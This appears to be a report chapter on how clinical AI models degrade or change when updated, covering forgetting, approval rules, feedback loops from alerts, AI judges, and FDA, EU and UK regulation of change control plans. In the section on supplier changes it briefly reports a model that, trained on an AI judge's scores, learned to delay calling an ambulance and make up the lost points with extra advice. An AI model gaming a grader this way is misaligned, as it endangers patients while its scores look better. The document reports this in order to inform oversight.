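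Updates are especially likely to harm a model's ability to recognise rare conditions. If a condition affects one patient in 2,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the next 1,000 patients will have it. A model updated only on those patients could lose its ability to recognise the condition, and a test on patients who also lack the condition would not show the loss.

In *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting in a sepsis model. They trained it on intensive care patients in San Diego, then at two hospitals in Atlanta and one in Boston. After the first stage, 37.3% of its alerts in San Diego were correct. After ordinary fine-tuning at the other three hospitals, only 31.3% were, so the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 1.7 to 2.2. The model also caught fewer septic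 patients in San Diego, so the increase in false alerts was not a trade-off for fewer missed cases.

The researchers reduced forgetting by discouraging changes to parameters that were important for earlier hospitals and by mixing data from earlier patients into each new round of training. To protect privacy, they passed on the output of the network's first layer instead of the patients' records. With both measures, 39.3% of the alerts in San Diego were correct at the end, slightly more than at the start.

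The problem also occurs outside sepsis. *AttenGluco* (2025) describes a model for forecasting blood glucose that became less accurate on earlier groups of patients as it trained on new ones. *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* reports a similar loss of accuracy in models that identify blood cells.

Forgetting San Diego does no harm if the final model is used only in Boston, but it matters if the vendor sends one model to every hospital or if the kinds of patients it has forgotten return. In the Toronto simulation, training on the latest 60 days gave the best results, but a model updated that way in late summer would get no data from a recent flu season. Recent data help a model adjust to drift, but leaving out older data can make it forget. Ong and colleagues faced the same conflict with a model that traces blood vessels at the back of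 the eye. The model was trained on healthy eyes and made large errors on diseased ones, so they retrained it on diseased eyes. A clinic needs it to work on both.

### Small declines that add up

A rule might allow each new version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. Ten such updates could lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, and it can happen when they test each new drug only against the previous one.

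Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules for approving updates. A new version was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lowered neither by more than 5 points. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures switched roles with each update. If the original version had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, two updates would reduce these to 88.75% and 78.75%, even though each update would be acceptable when compared with the version before it.

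| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% |
| Update 1 | 87.5% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 88.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 86.25% | 80% |
| Update 4 | 87.5% | 77.5% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the second is already worse than the original on both measures. After 16 updates, both measures would be 10 points lower than the original's. In the simulations, a rule that compared each candidate only with the latest approved version consistently allowed this kind of decline.

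If the system has improved a lot since the original version, a candidate compared only with the original can lose most of that improvement and still pass. Feng and colleagues instead compare each candidate with every version approved so far, which would stop the series above at the second update.

If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a manufacturer that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Approval rules can limit these mistakes. One rule keeps the expected number of mistaken approvals below 0.2 over a set period. Another lets the manufacturer earn more chances by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark.

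Stricter rules can delay good updates. In a simulation where the proposed versions alternately got better and worse, the rule based only on the latest version gave the best average performance. The authors think the first simulation is less realistic, since a manufacturer is unlikely to submit only bad updates. They add that even well-meant changes, such as using fewer inputs to make a product simpler, can lower accuracy.

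The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays the same. If it changes, a version that performed well last year may perform badly now, and old comparisons become unreliable. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this harder case.

### Alerts that change the next training data

When an alert prompts effective treatment, the outcome it predicts becomes less common. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with certain warning signs would die under ordinary care, but treatment prompted by an alert saves 20 of them. The hospital's records will then show a 20% death rate for patients with these signs. If the hospital retrains the model on these records and sends alerts only when the predicted risk is above 30%, the alerts will stop and deaths will return to 40 of every 100. The alerts would resume only after the model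 was retrained on records that included those deaths.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this loop with the records of about 130,000 intensive care patients. In the mildest case, staff prevented 5% of the deaths that a model had correctly predicted. After one retraining on the changed records, the model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold that caught 90% of deaths, its specificity fell from 44% to 27%. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

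Those are large effects for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of them. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk, and that those patients died. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, the model would save four or five of them and the neglect would kill about four others, so the neglect would change almost as many records as the prevented deaths. Average specificity was 60% when the model had no effect on care, 48% when the share of prevented deaths was 5%, and 41% when it was 50%, so the drop was not proportional to the number of lives saved.

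One model can also interfere with another. Severe kidney injury sometimes leads to death, so a model that helps staff prevent kidney injury also changes the records used to train a later mortality model. In the simulations, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity as a result. When the two models ran together, each made the other's predictions less accurate because treatment prompted by one changed the condition the other had assessed.

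Feedback can also make false predictions come true. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts death for a patient who would survive with treatment. If the doctor trusts the model and gives only palliative care, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. Retraining on that record then makes the model predict more deaths among similar patients.

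Adam and colleagues simulated this on 31,269 intensive care stays. When doctors fully trusted the model, its false alarms increased with each update, although for one type of model the AUROC barely changed. Models retrained only on the latest year were among the worst affected, because they had no older, uncorrupted records to learn from.

The researchers describe this as a worst case, and it is extreme. About 10% of the patients died, and the models initially gave false alarms for 20% of the survivors. If every false alarm led to a death, deaths would nearly triple, from 100 to 280 per 1,000 patients, and a hospital would notice. The loop was weaker when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

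A less extreme version is harder to detect. Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk of death for each of 100 patients, although only 60 would die with full treatment. Doctors treat them less aggressively because of the prediction, and 80 die. The model now looks perfectly calibrated and would pass an audit that compares predictions with outcomes, even though its use led to 20 more deaths. Updating the model on these patients would preserve the error, because the records contain no sign of it.

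Retraining can make a model too optimistic about dangerous signs when its alerts have prevented harm, or too pessimistic when its pessimistic predictions have led doctors to withhold treatment. To tell which has happened, a hospital needs to know what staff did in response to the predictions, as well as the predictions and outcomes themselves.

### Changes that come from a supplier

Hospitals can plan their own retraining, but suppliers may also change a system that the hospital regards as finished. Ong and colleagues describe an upgrade to image management software from Heidelberg Engineering, which makes eye scanners. The upgrade was meant to add features and improve security, but it also changed the resolution of exported images and the results of software that traces the layers of the eye.

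A supplier can update software built on a language model by replacing the model, rewriting the instructions sent with each request or changing the documents the software looks up. *MUSCLE* (2024) measured the effect of replacing a general-purpose language model with a newer one in software built for a particular task. In some combinations of model and task, more than 60% of cases got worse. New errors were more common when the newer model was only slightly better overall. The tasks included summarising everyday chats, where even a small drop in a continuous score can count as an error, so the figure does not estimate how often clinical advice would become wrong.

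*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several ways developers can limit such errors, including training the new model to imitate the old one and keeping the old model running so that software can choose between the two models' answers. Hospitals that buy a finished product usually have to rely on the supplier to use these methods.

Changing only the instructions can have large effects. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite a study of instructions intended to stop language models giving confident answers on thin evidence. The instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when one AI system graded the answers, but by only 13.1 points when the grader was built on a different model. They also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model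 tested.

Suppliers increasingly use such graders, known as AI judges, because clinicians can't read everything that language models write. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge becomes part of the treatment process once its scores determine which version patients get. If a supplier tries many sets of instructions and keeps the highest-scoring set, the supplier also favours any errors that the judge misses.

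Software that writes up a consultation might leave out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In one study, AI judges were good at detecting added or altered facts but little better than chance at detecting missing ones. A supplier that relied on such a judge could release an update that scores higher but omits more warnings. In another study, a model trained on a judge's scores learned to delay the most urgent instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and to recover the lost points by adding extra advice. Neither study shows how many patients would be harmed.

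The judge can change as well. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A supplier's claim that a new version scores better is therefore hard to interpret unless the same judge, with the same instructions, graded both versions.

### The harm of not updating

A hospital could avoid these problems by keeping the old version, but old models also harm patients when their errors grow. For example, the unadjusted EuroSCORE model overestimated deaths after heart surgery, which could have led surgeons to refuse operations to patients who would have benefited.

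Adam and colleagues simulated three versions of a model over about two decades, and their results show the risks of both updating a model and leaving it unchanged. The version trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never changed did much worse than one updated every year with accurate records, but better than one updated every year with records that its own false alarms had corrupted. The value of an update therefore depends heavily on whether the new data still show what would happen to patients without the model's influence.

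The size of the update also matters. Recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked, so it is unlikely to cause the unexpected errors described above. It can still do harm if the outcomes used to recalibrate are misleading. If a hospital recalibrated after its alerts had prevented many deaths, everyone's predicted risk would drop, and some patients who needed an alert would fall below the threshold.

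### Testing and releasing an update

Before release, a hospital or supplier can run the old and new versions on a frozen test set, a fixed collection of cases not used to develop either one. The set should include rare conditions and errors that earlier updates corrected, since an ordinary sample may contain neither. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that assessors should not know which version produced each answer.

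Once developers revise a model because of its results on a frozen test set, the set has influenced the model and is no longer an independent test. The set also becomes less like the hospital's current patients over time, so the hospital needs some recent cases too.

Running the new version in silent mode beside the old one provides these and reduces the number of cases clinicians need to review. In the example at the start of this section, if the answer is yes or no, the two versions disagree about 110 of the 1,000 patients. Clinicians need to review only those 110 to learn that the new version is right in 70 cases and wrong in 40. This review would miss the 30 patients whom both versions got wrong, so clinicians should also check a random sample of the cases where the versions agree.

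The comparison can still be unfair, because staff see the old version's alerts. If only the old version flags a patient and treatment then prevents sepsis, its alert will look like a false alarm in the record, and the new version will appear to have been correct. A version that raises fewer alerts could therefore look better than it is. Reviewers have to judge whether the patient was in danger when the alert appeared, not just look at what happened afterwards.

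In a staged release, the hospital introduces the new version on one ward, then on several, and finally everywhere. This limits the number of patients exposed to a fault and gives staff time to learn how the new version differs. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose matching the evidence required for an update to its risk. For a narrow, low-risk change, a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release may be enough. A broad change that could cause serious harm and would be hard to reverse first needs a study during the hospital's normal work.

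The hospital also needs a way to return to the previous version (rollback) and should decide in advance what will trigger it. In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) propose three levels of alarm, which lead staff to investigate, recalibrate or roll back. They would require a review if, for example, the AUROC fell by more than 5%. They have not tested these suggestions, and the AUROC trigger would have missed one of the feedback loops that Adam and colleagues simulated. Al-Horani and Tadesse also advise retraining every 6 to 12 months, which could make a stable model worse.

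Rollback works only if the update caused the problem. If the patient population has changed, the previous version will probably perform poorly too. Rollback also requires the supplier to keep the previous version available, along with its instructions, documents and thresholds, and staff may have to relearn how it works.

None of these checks repairs training data that the system's own alerts have changed. To repair it, the hospital needs a record of what happens to patients without the system's help. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that the researchers who ran the Mount Sinai simulations recommend recording when and how predictions influence care. Developers can then give the retrained model this information or leave the affected patients out of its training data. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, both methods only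 partly restored accuracy. Adam and colleagues had more success leaving out every patient the model had flagged, but they also kept the original training data, which no alert had influenced.

For systems that make a diagnosis, *Medical machine learning operations* suggests having people label a small random set of cases themselves. This works for an X-ray because a fracture is there whether or not the software finds it. It doesn't work for a forecast, because treatment may prevent the death that the software predicted. The closest substitute is a group of similar patients whose staff saw no forecast. Patients whose alerts went unanswered are a poor choice, because nurses may ignore alerts about patients who look well.

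A hospital can collect better data by first introducing a system to its wards in random order. For the first few months, records from the wards still waiting would show what happens without alerts, and every ward would eventually get the system. The hospital would have to save those records for later retraining, and they would gradually go out of date as treatment changed.

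## How do regulators approve systems that will change?

Before a hospital can test an update to a medical device, the manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to release it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence about one version of a device and authorises that version for a stated use. This works well for an artificial hip, whose design rarely changes, but less well for software that its makers revise every few months. In 2017, the FDA acknowledged that the device rules, which Congress had enacted more than 40 years earlier, were not well suited to such software.

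### Why most authorised AI is locked

Medical devices reach the US market by three main routes. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most other manufacturers use the 510(k) route, showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

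Whichever route a device takes to market, FDA's decision applies to the version the agency reviewed, so a later change can require another submission. A change to a device with premarket approval generally requires a supplement to the application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For a 510(k) device, FDA guidance helps manufacturers decide, based on risk, whether a software change needs a new submission.

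Many manufacturers avoid the problem by not changing the model. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after its release, notes that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026 and that AI devices on the market are generally locked. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, attribute the same practice in Europe to the documentation and cost of a new assessment. A locked model's test results still apply to the software, but the patients can change. If the model's performance gradually declines, FDA may not find out, because manufacturers don't have to report a gradual decline.

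### Which decision support counts as a device?

These rules apply only to software that is legally a device. Congress has exempted some decision support for health professionals, and FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets the exemption. The 2022 guidance was in force in November 2025. FDA issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

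The exemption has two central conditions, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The software must support a clinician's judgement rather than replace or direct it, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the 2026 approach as relaxing oversight of tools that clinicians can check in this way. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

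The PharmaCheck rule on anticoagulants would probably meet both conditions, because a doctor can look up the patient's creatinine clearance and compare it with the limit of 30. A neural network that combines dozens of measurements into a sepsis score is harder to check, especially for a nurse who has to respond within minutes. A list of the main factors behind the score helps, but the nurse can't tell from it whether the model weighted them correctly. Such a system is therefore more likely to count as a device.

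### The change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree with FDA on future changes to a device when it applies to sell it. FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (IntuitionLabs). FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025. Manufacturers can use a plan on any of the three routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

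A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what results the new version has to achieve.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks.

A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan can release the changes listed in it without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. But the plan does not give general permission to let the model keep learning on its own, add new intended uses or replace the model without restriction (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*). In practice, patients encounter such a device as a series of locked versions, each of which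 has passed a test agreed in advance.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients who were not in its training data. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version performed no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. Together, these requirements limit the gradual decline in performance that a series of approved updates can cause.

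### A plan for a sepsis alert

Suppose a manufacturer sells a sepsis alert for adults in emergency departments and general wards. The following plan and its numbers are invented for illustration.

The manufacturer lists two changes in the description of modifications. It may recalibrate the scores for each hospital up to four times a year, and it may retrain the model on newer records once a year, keeping the same inputs and model type.

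Under the protocol, the manufacturer tests each retrained version on at least 400 septic patients whose records were not used in training. The new version must catch at least 60% of them before a doctor orders antibiotics, and at least 15% of its alerts must be correct. The manufacturer must also show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is no more than 5 percentage points below that of any earlier authorised version. Measured sensitivity may not fall by more than 5 points in either patients under 70 or those aged 70 or over. A version that passes runs in silent mode for a month before release, and the manufacturer keeps the old version available.

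In the impact assessment, the manufacturer considers the two changes both separately and together. For example, if the alerts have prevented deaths, retraining and recalibrating on the newer records could each make the scores too low. The manufacturer therefore keeps the original training data and leaves out patients whom the alert flagged.

A year later, the manufacturer tests a retrained version on 400 septic patients.

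| Septic patients | Old version catches | New version catches | Caught only by the new version | Caught only by the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 (250 patients) | 149 (60%) | 170 (68%) | 24 | 3 |
| 70 or over (150 patients) | 99 (66%) | 90 (60%) | 2 | 11 |
| All (400 patients) | 248 (62%) | 260 (65%) | 26 | 14 |

Overall sensitivity rises by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 3, so the new version easily passes the overall comparison. But sensitivity falls by 6 points among patients aged 70 or over. The two versions disagree about 13 of these patients, and the old version is right about 11 of them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The manufacturer can't release this version under the plan. It can correct the model and test it on new patients, or it can submit a separate application asking FDA to authorise this version.

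The permitted loss of 5 points may look generous, but a stricter limit needs far more patients. Suppose the two versions are in fact equally sensitive and disagree about 10% of septic patients. For an 80% chance of passing the overall comparison, the manufacturer needs:

septic patients = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / (permitted loss)²

Showing that an update loses no more than 5 points takes about 314 septic patients, and lowering the limit to 2 points raises that to 1,960. If 4.1% of encounters involve sepsis, as in the test of the second Epic model at Michigan, finding 1,960 cases would take about 48,000 encounters. A strict limit can therefore block harmless updates because the manufacturer has too few patients to prove them harmless.

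The plan also covers only what the manufacturer foresaw.

| Proposed change | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate after a hospital replaces its laboratory equipment | Yes, if it passes the tests |
| Retrain on newer records with the same inputs | Yes, if it passes the tests |
| Add a language model that reads doctors' notes | No, because the manufacturer did not list it |
| Offer the alert for children | No, because this is a new intended use |
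| Let the model learn from each new patient without a test | No |

When the San Diego group added a language model to COMPOSER, the share of its alerts that were correct more than doubled on data from past patients. Under this plan, an improvement of that kind would need a new application, while small adjustments would go through easily.

### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, the devices authorised in 2023 and 2025 would have only 15 plans between them.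 The studies probably identified devices or plans differently, but in both, at least five in six devices had no plan.

Dabek's group found a list of modifications in 90% of the plans it examined, a protocol in 83% and an impact assessment in 72%. The missing parts may exist but be absent from the public records. Even so, a hospital that can't see the protocol doesn't know what an update had to achieve before the hospital received it. About three quarters of the plans described how the manufacturer would notify users, most often by changing the label or the instructions for use, which busy staff may not reread.

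Dabek's group calls the low use a missed opportunity. They could not identify what holds manufacturers back, since both experienced and inexperienced companies had obtained plans. One possible reason is that many useful changes are hard to predict. Freyer and colleagues add that US manufacturers have found a plan to be only as flexible as the regulator allows.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

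Language models make prediction even harder, because suppliers can change the software in many ways and the range of possible requests has no clear limit. On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. It leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers. Covington expects formal guidance to be months or years away.

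Few such devices exist. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for medical decisions, so whether it counts as a generative AI device depends on the definition.

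FDA says its usual method, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may be impractical when the possible range is so large (Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It proposes instead to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from giving information, through directing someone to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics gives some of the examples from FDA's paper.

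| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A manufacturer could not lower the risk rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. FDA is also considering a higher rating for software that patients use themselves, because patients may be unable to recognise a mistake. A conversation can begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions, so reviewers would look at realistic conversations as they develop. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a fault.

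### Examining software like a clinician

The FDA is considering a competency review for approval, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first put the finished product through standard tests, or benchmarks. Testing only the underlying language model would not be enough, because the instructions and documents added to it also affect the advice.

The paper has ten groups of benchmarks. Some test for faults described earlier, such as advice that changes when a user rephrases or repeats a question. Others test whether the software recognises an emergency, asks for missing information, adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and stays within its intended use when a user tries to manipulate it.

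The manufacturer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. FDA lists five methods: tests on stored patient data, silent use in a working clinic, conversations with actors who play patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, and not every product would need a prospective study. Where no single answer is correct, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. An AI judge could grade the answers if it met the independence requirements that apply to human experts.

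This is sensible because testing every case is impossible, but passing an exam is weaker evidence of untested skills in software than in a doctor. Public benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data, as FDA acknowledges, and a high score then partly reflects memorization.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises a more basic objection. Manufacturers normally derive the pass mark for a test from a statement of what the device should do, and the paper does not discuss how to write that statement for software with variable outputs. Benchmarks make parts of the right behaviour testable, but someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable and how many dangerous ones to tolerate.

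### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after

FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for drift. The benchmark results at approval would be the baseline for judging later changes.

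Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products authorised, has argued for this exchange since 2024. It says a premarket study covers one version and one group of patients, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Companies would also save money before they had any sales.

Monitoring gives information that a small study can't, but it can be slow. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a dangerous error, and clinicians review 200 random answers a month. In about 37% of months, they will see no dangerous errors. If the product gives 100,000 answers a month, patients or clinicians will receive about 500 dangerous ones each month. A premarket test of 200 cases would be equally likely to miss the problem, but no patient would depend on the answers.

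The exchange also depends on someone doing the monitoring, and many hospitals do little of it today. FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should share the work. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers and doubts that FDA would honor the exchange. FDA's guidance on other devices already allows later data to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

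### Changes made by the model's supplier

A device manufacturer might not control the language model inside its product. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect changes that the supplier makes to the model, and suggests repeating the benchmarks afterwards. A change control plan could cover some updates, and a manufacturer can promise to test any new model. But the manufacturer can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify fully in advance.

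FDA's other idea is a voluntary master file. The supplier would give FDA confidential information about its model, including the origin of the training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. A device manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its product was safe. Suppliers may see little reason to take part, and FDA asks what would make the scheme useful despite this.

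### Replies from industry, clinicians and patients

FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely (RAPS's *GenAI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and suppliers of language models, supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. It argues that without such criteria, two manufacturers could describe similar products differently, and companies might design products to fall just inside an easier category. It also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default, because a tool that collects questions for the next appointment is very different from one that changes a dose.

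The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability that software may not have. It prefers testing each intended task and reporting where the system is unreliable. This approach fits the evidence on language models better than a general pass mark does. However, FDA's proposal also ties the benchmarks to the intended use, so the practical difference may be small.

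Groups representing healthcare providers want manufacturers, rather than doctors, to be responsible for safety and performance, because manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for faults in the model itself. But a manufacturer can't see that nurses at one hospital open charts too late to act on an alert, so some testing still has to happen at each hospital. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation.

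Industry is less united behind compulsory monitoring. In an earlier FDA consultation, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules were sufficient and that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could harm safety and innovation (MedTech Dive). But if companies want to provide less evidence before approval, FDA needs a way to ensure that they provide evidence afterward.

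*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also sent comments. Under the proposed exchange, patients would get useful products sooner, but the first users would be exposed to faults that a longer study might have found.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposes separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. In *JAMA Health Forum*, he argues that Congress should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the plan.

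There is a good case for regulating models that a hospital builds for its own use differently from models built elsewhere. The hospital knows the operating environment, has data on its patients' outcomes and can correct the model when a laboratory test changes. But the same people may build the model, test it and decide whether it is safe, and a poor model can look good when tested on a small group of patients. The case becomes much weaker once other hospitals start using the model.

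The European Union exempts devices that a hospital makes for its own use from some requirements if no equivalent product is on sale and the hospital doesn't transfer the device. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing transfers to other hospitals for reasons such as patient health. The proposal would also let hospitals keep using their own device for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. Freyer and colleagues warn that nearly any medical software could meet the patient-health condition. A technology company could also supply software under a hospital's name and so avoid its own assessment.

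### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, two laws govern changes to an AI device. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. The Act exempts changes that the manufacturer defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This resembles the US plan, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be (*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). The Medical Device Regulation has a separate test, "significant change", so an update that the AI Act exempts may still need a new assessment under device law.

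The Commission's December 2025 proposal would add change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but point out that the plans would cover only anticipated changes, not models that keep learning from new data. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026.

An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley). It postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Legislators rejected a proposal to stop those requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Instead, the Commission may limit specific requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. Manufacturers planning an update today therefore don't know exactly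 which AI Act requirements they will have to meet in 2028.

In 2023, the United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles on change control plans. Manufacturers should define planned changes clearly and in a way that others can verify, but the principles are not themselves a route to approval. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and American officials discussed their continuing work on rules better suited to generative AI (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

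### Little evidence on patients' outcomes

A change control plan compares a new version with an authorised one, so its value depends partly on how much anyone knows about the authorised version. Lunde searched for trials and publications on all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
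| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Had a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The search covered one US trial register and one database of medical papers, so it may have missed trials registered elsewhere or under another product name. Some devices also have modest aims, such as software that measures the position of a breathing tube, which may need proof of accurate measurement more than a trial of mortality. But even if Lunde had missed nine in ten evaluations of patients' outcomes, the true share would be only about 2%.

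An update that passes its tests is therefore usually about as accurate as a product whose effect on patients nobody has measured. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute for measuring that effect when correct results reliably lead to better treatment, but in the Kenyan trial clinicians made better decisions without a clear improvement in patients' outcomes. Lunde attributes the lack of trials to weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running studies at several hospitals, and approval routes that rely on similarity to older devices. On the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can compare its product with an older device that never had a trial of patients' outcomes either.
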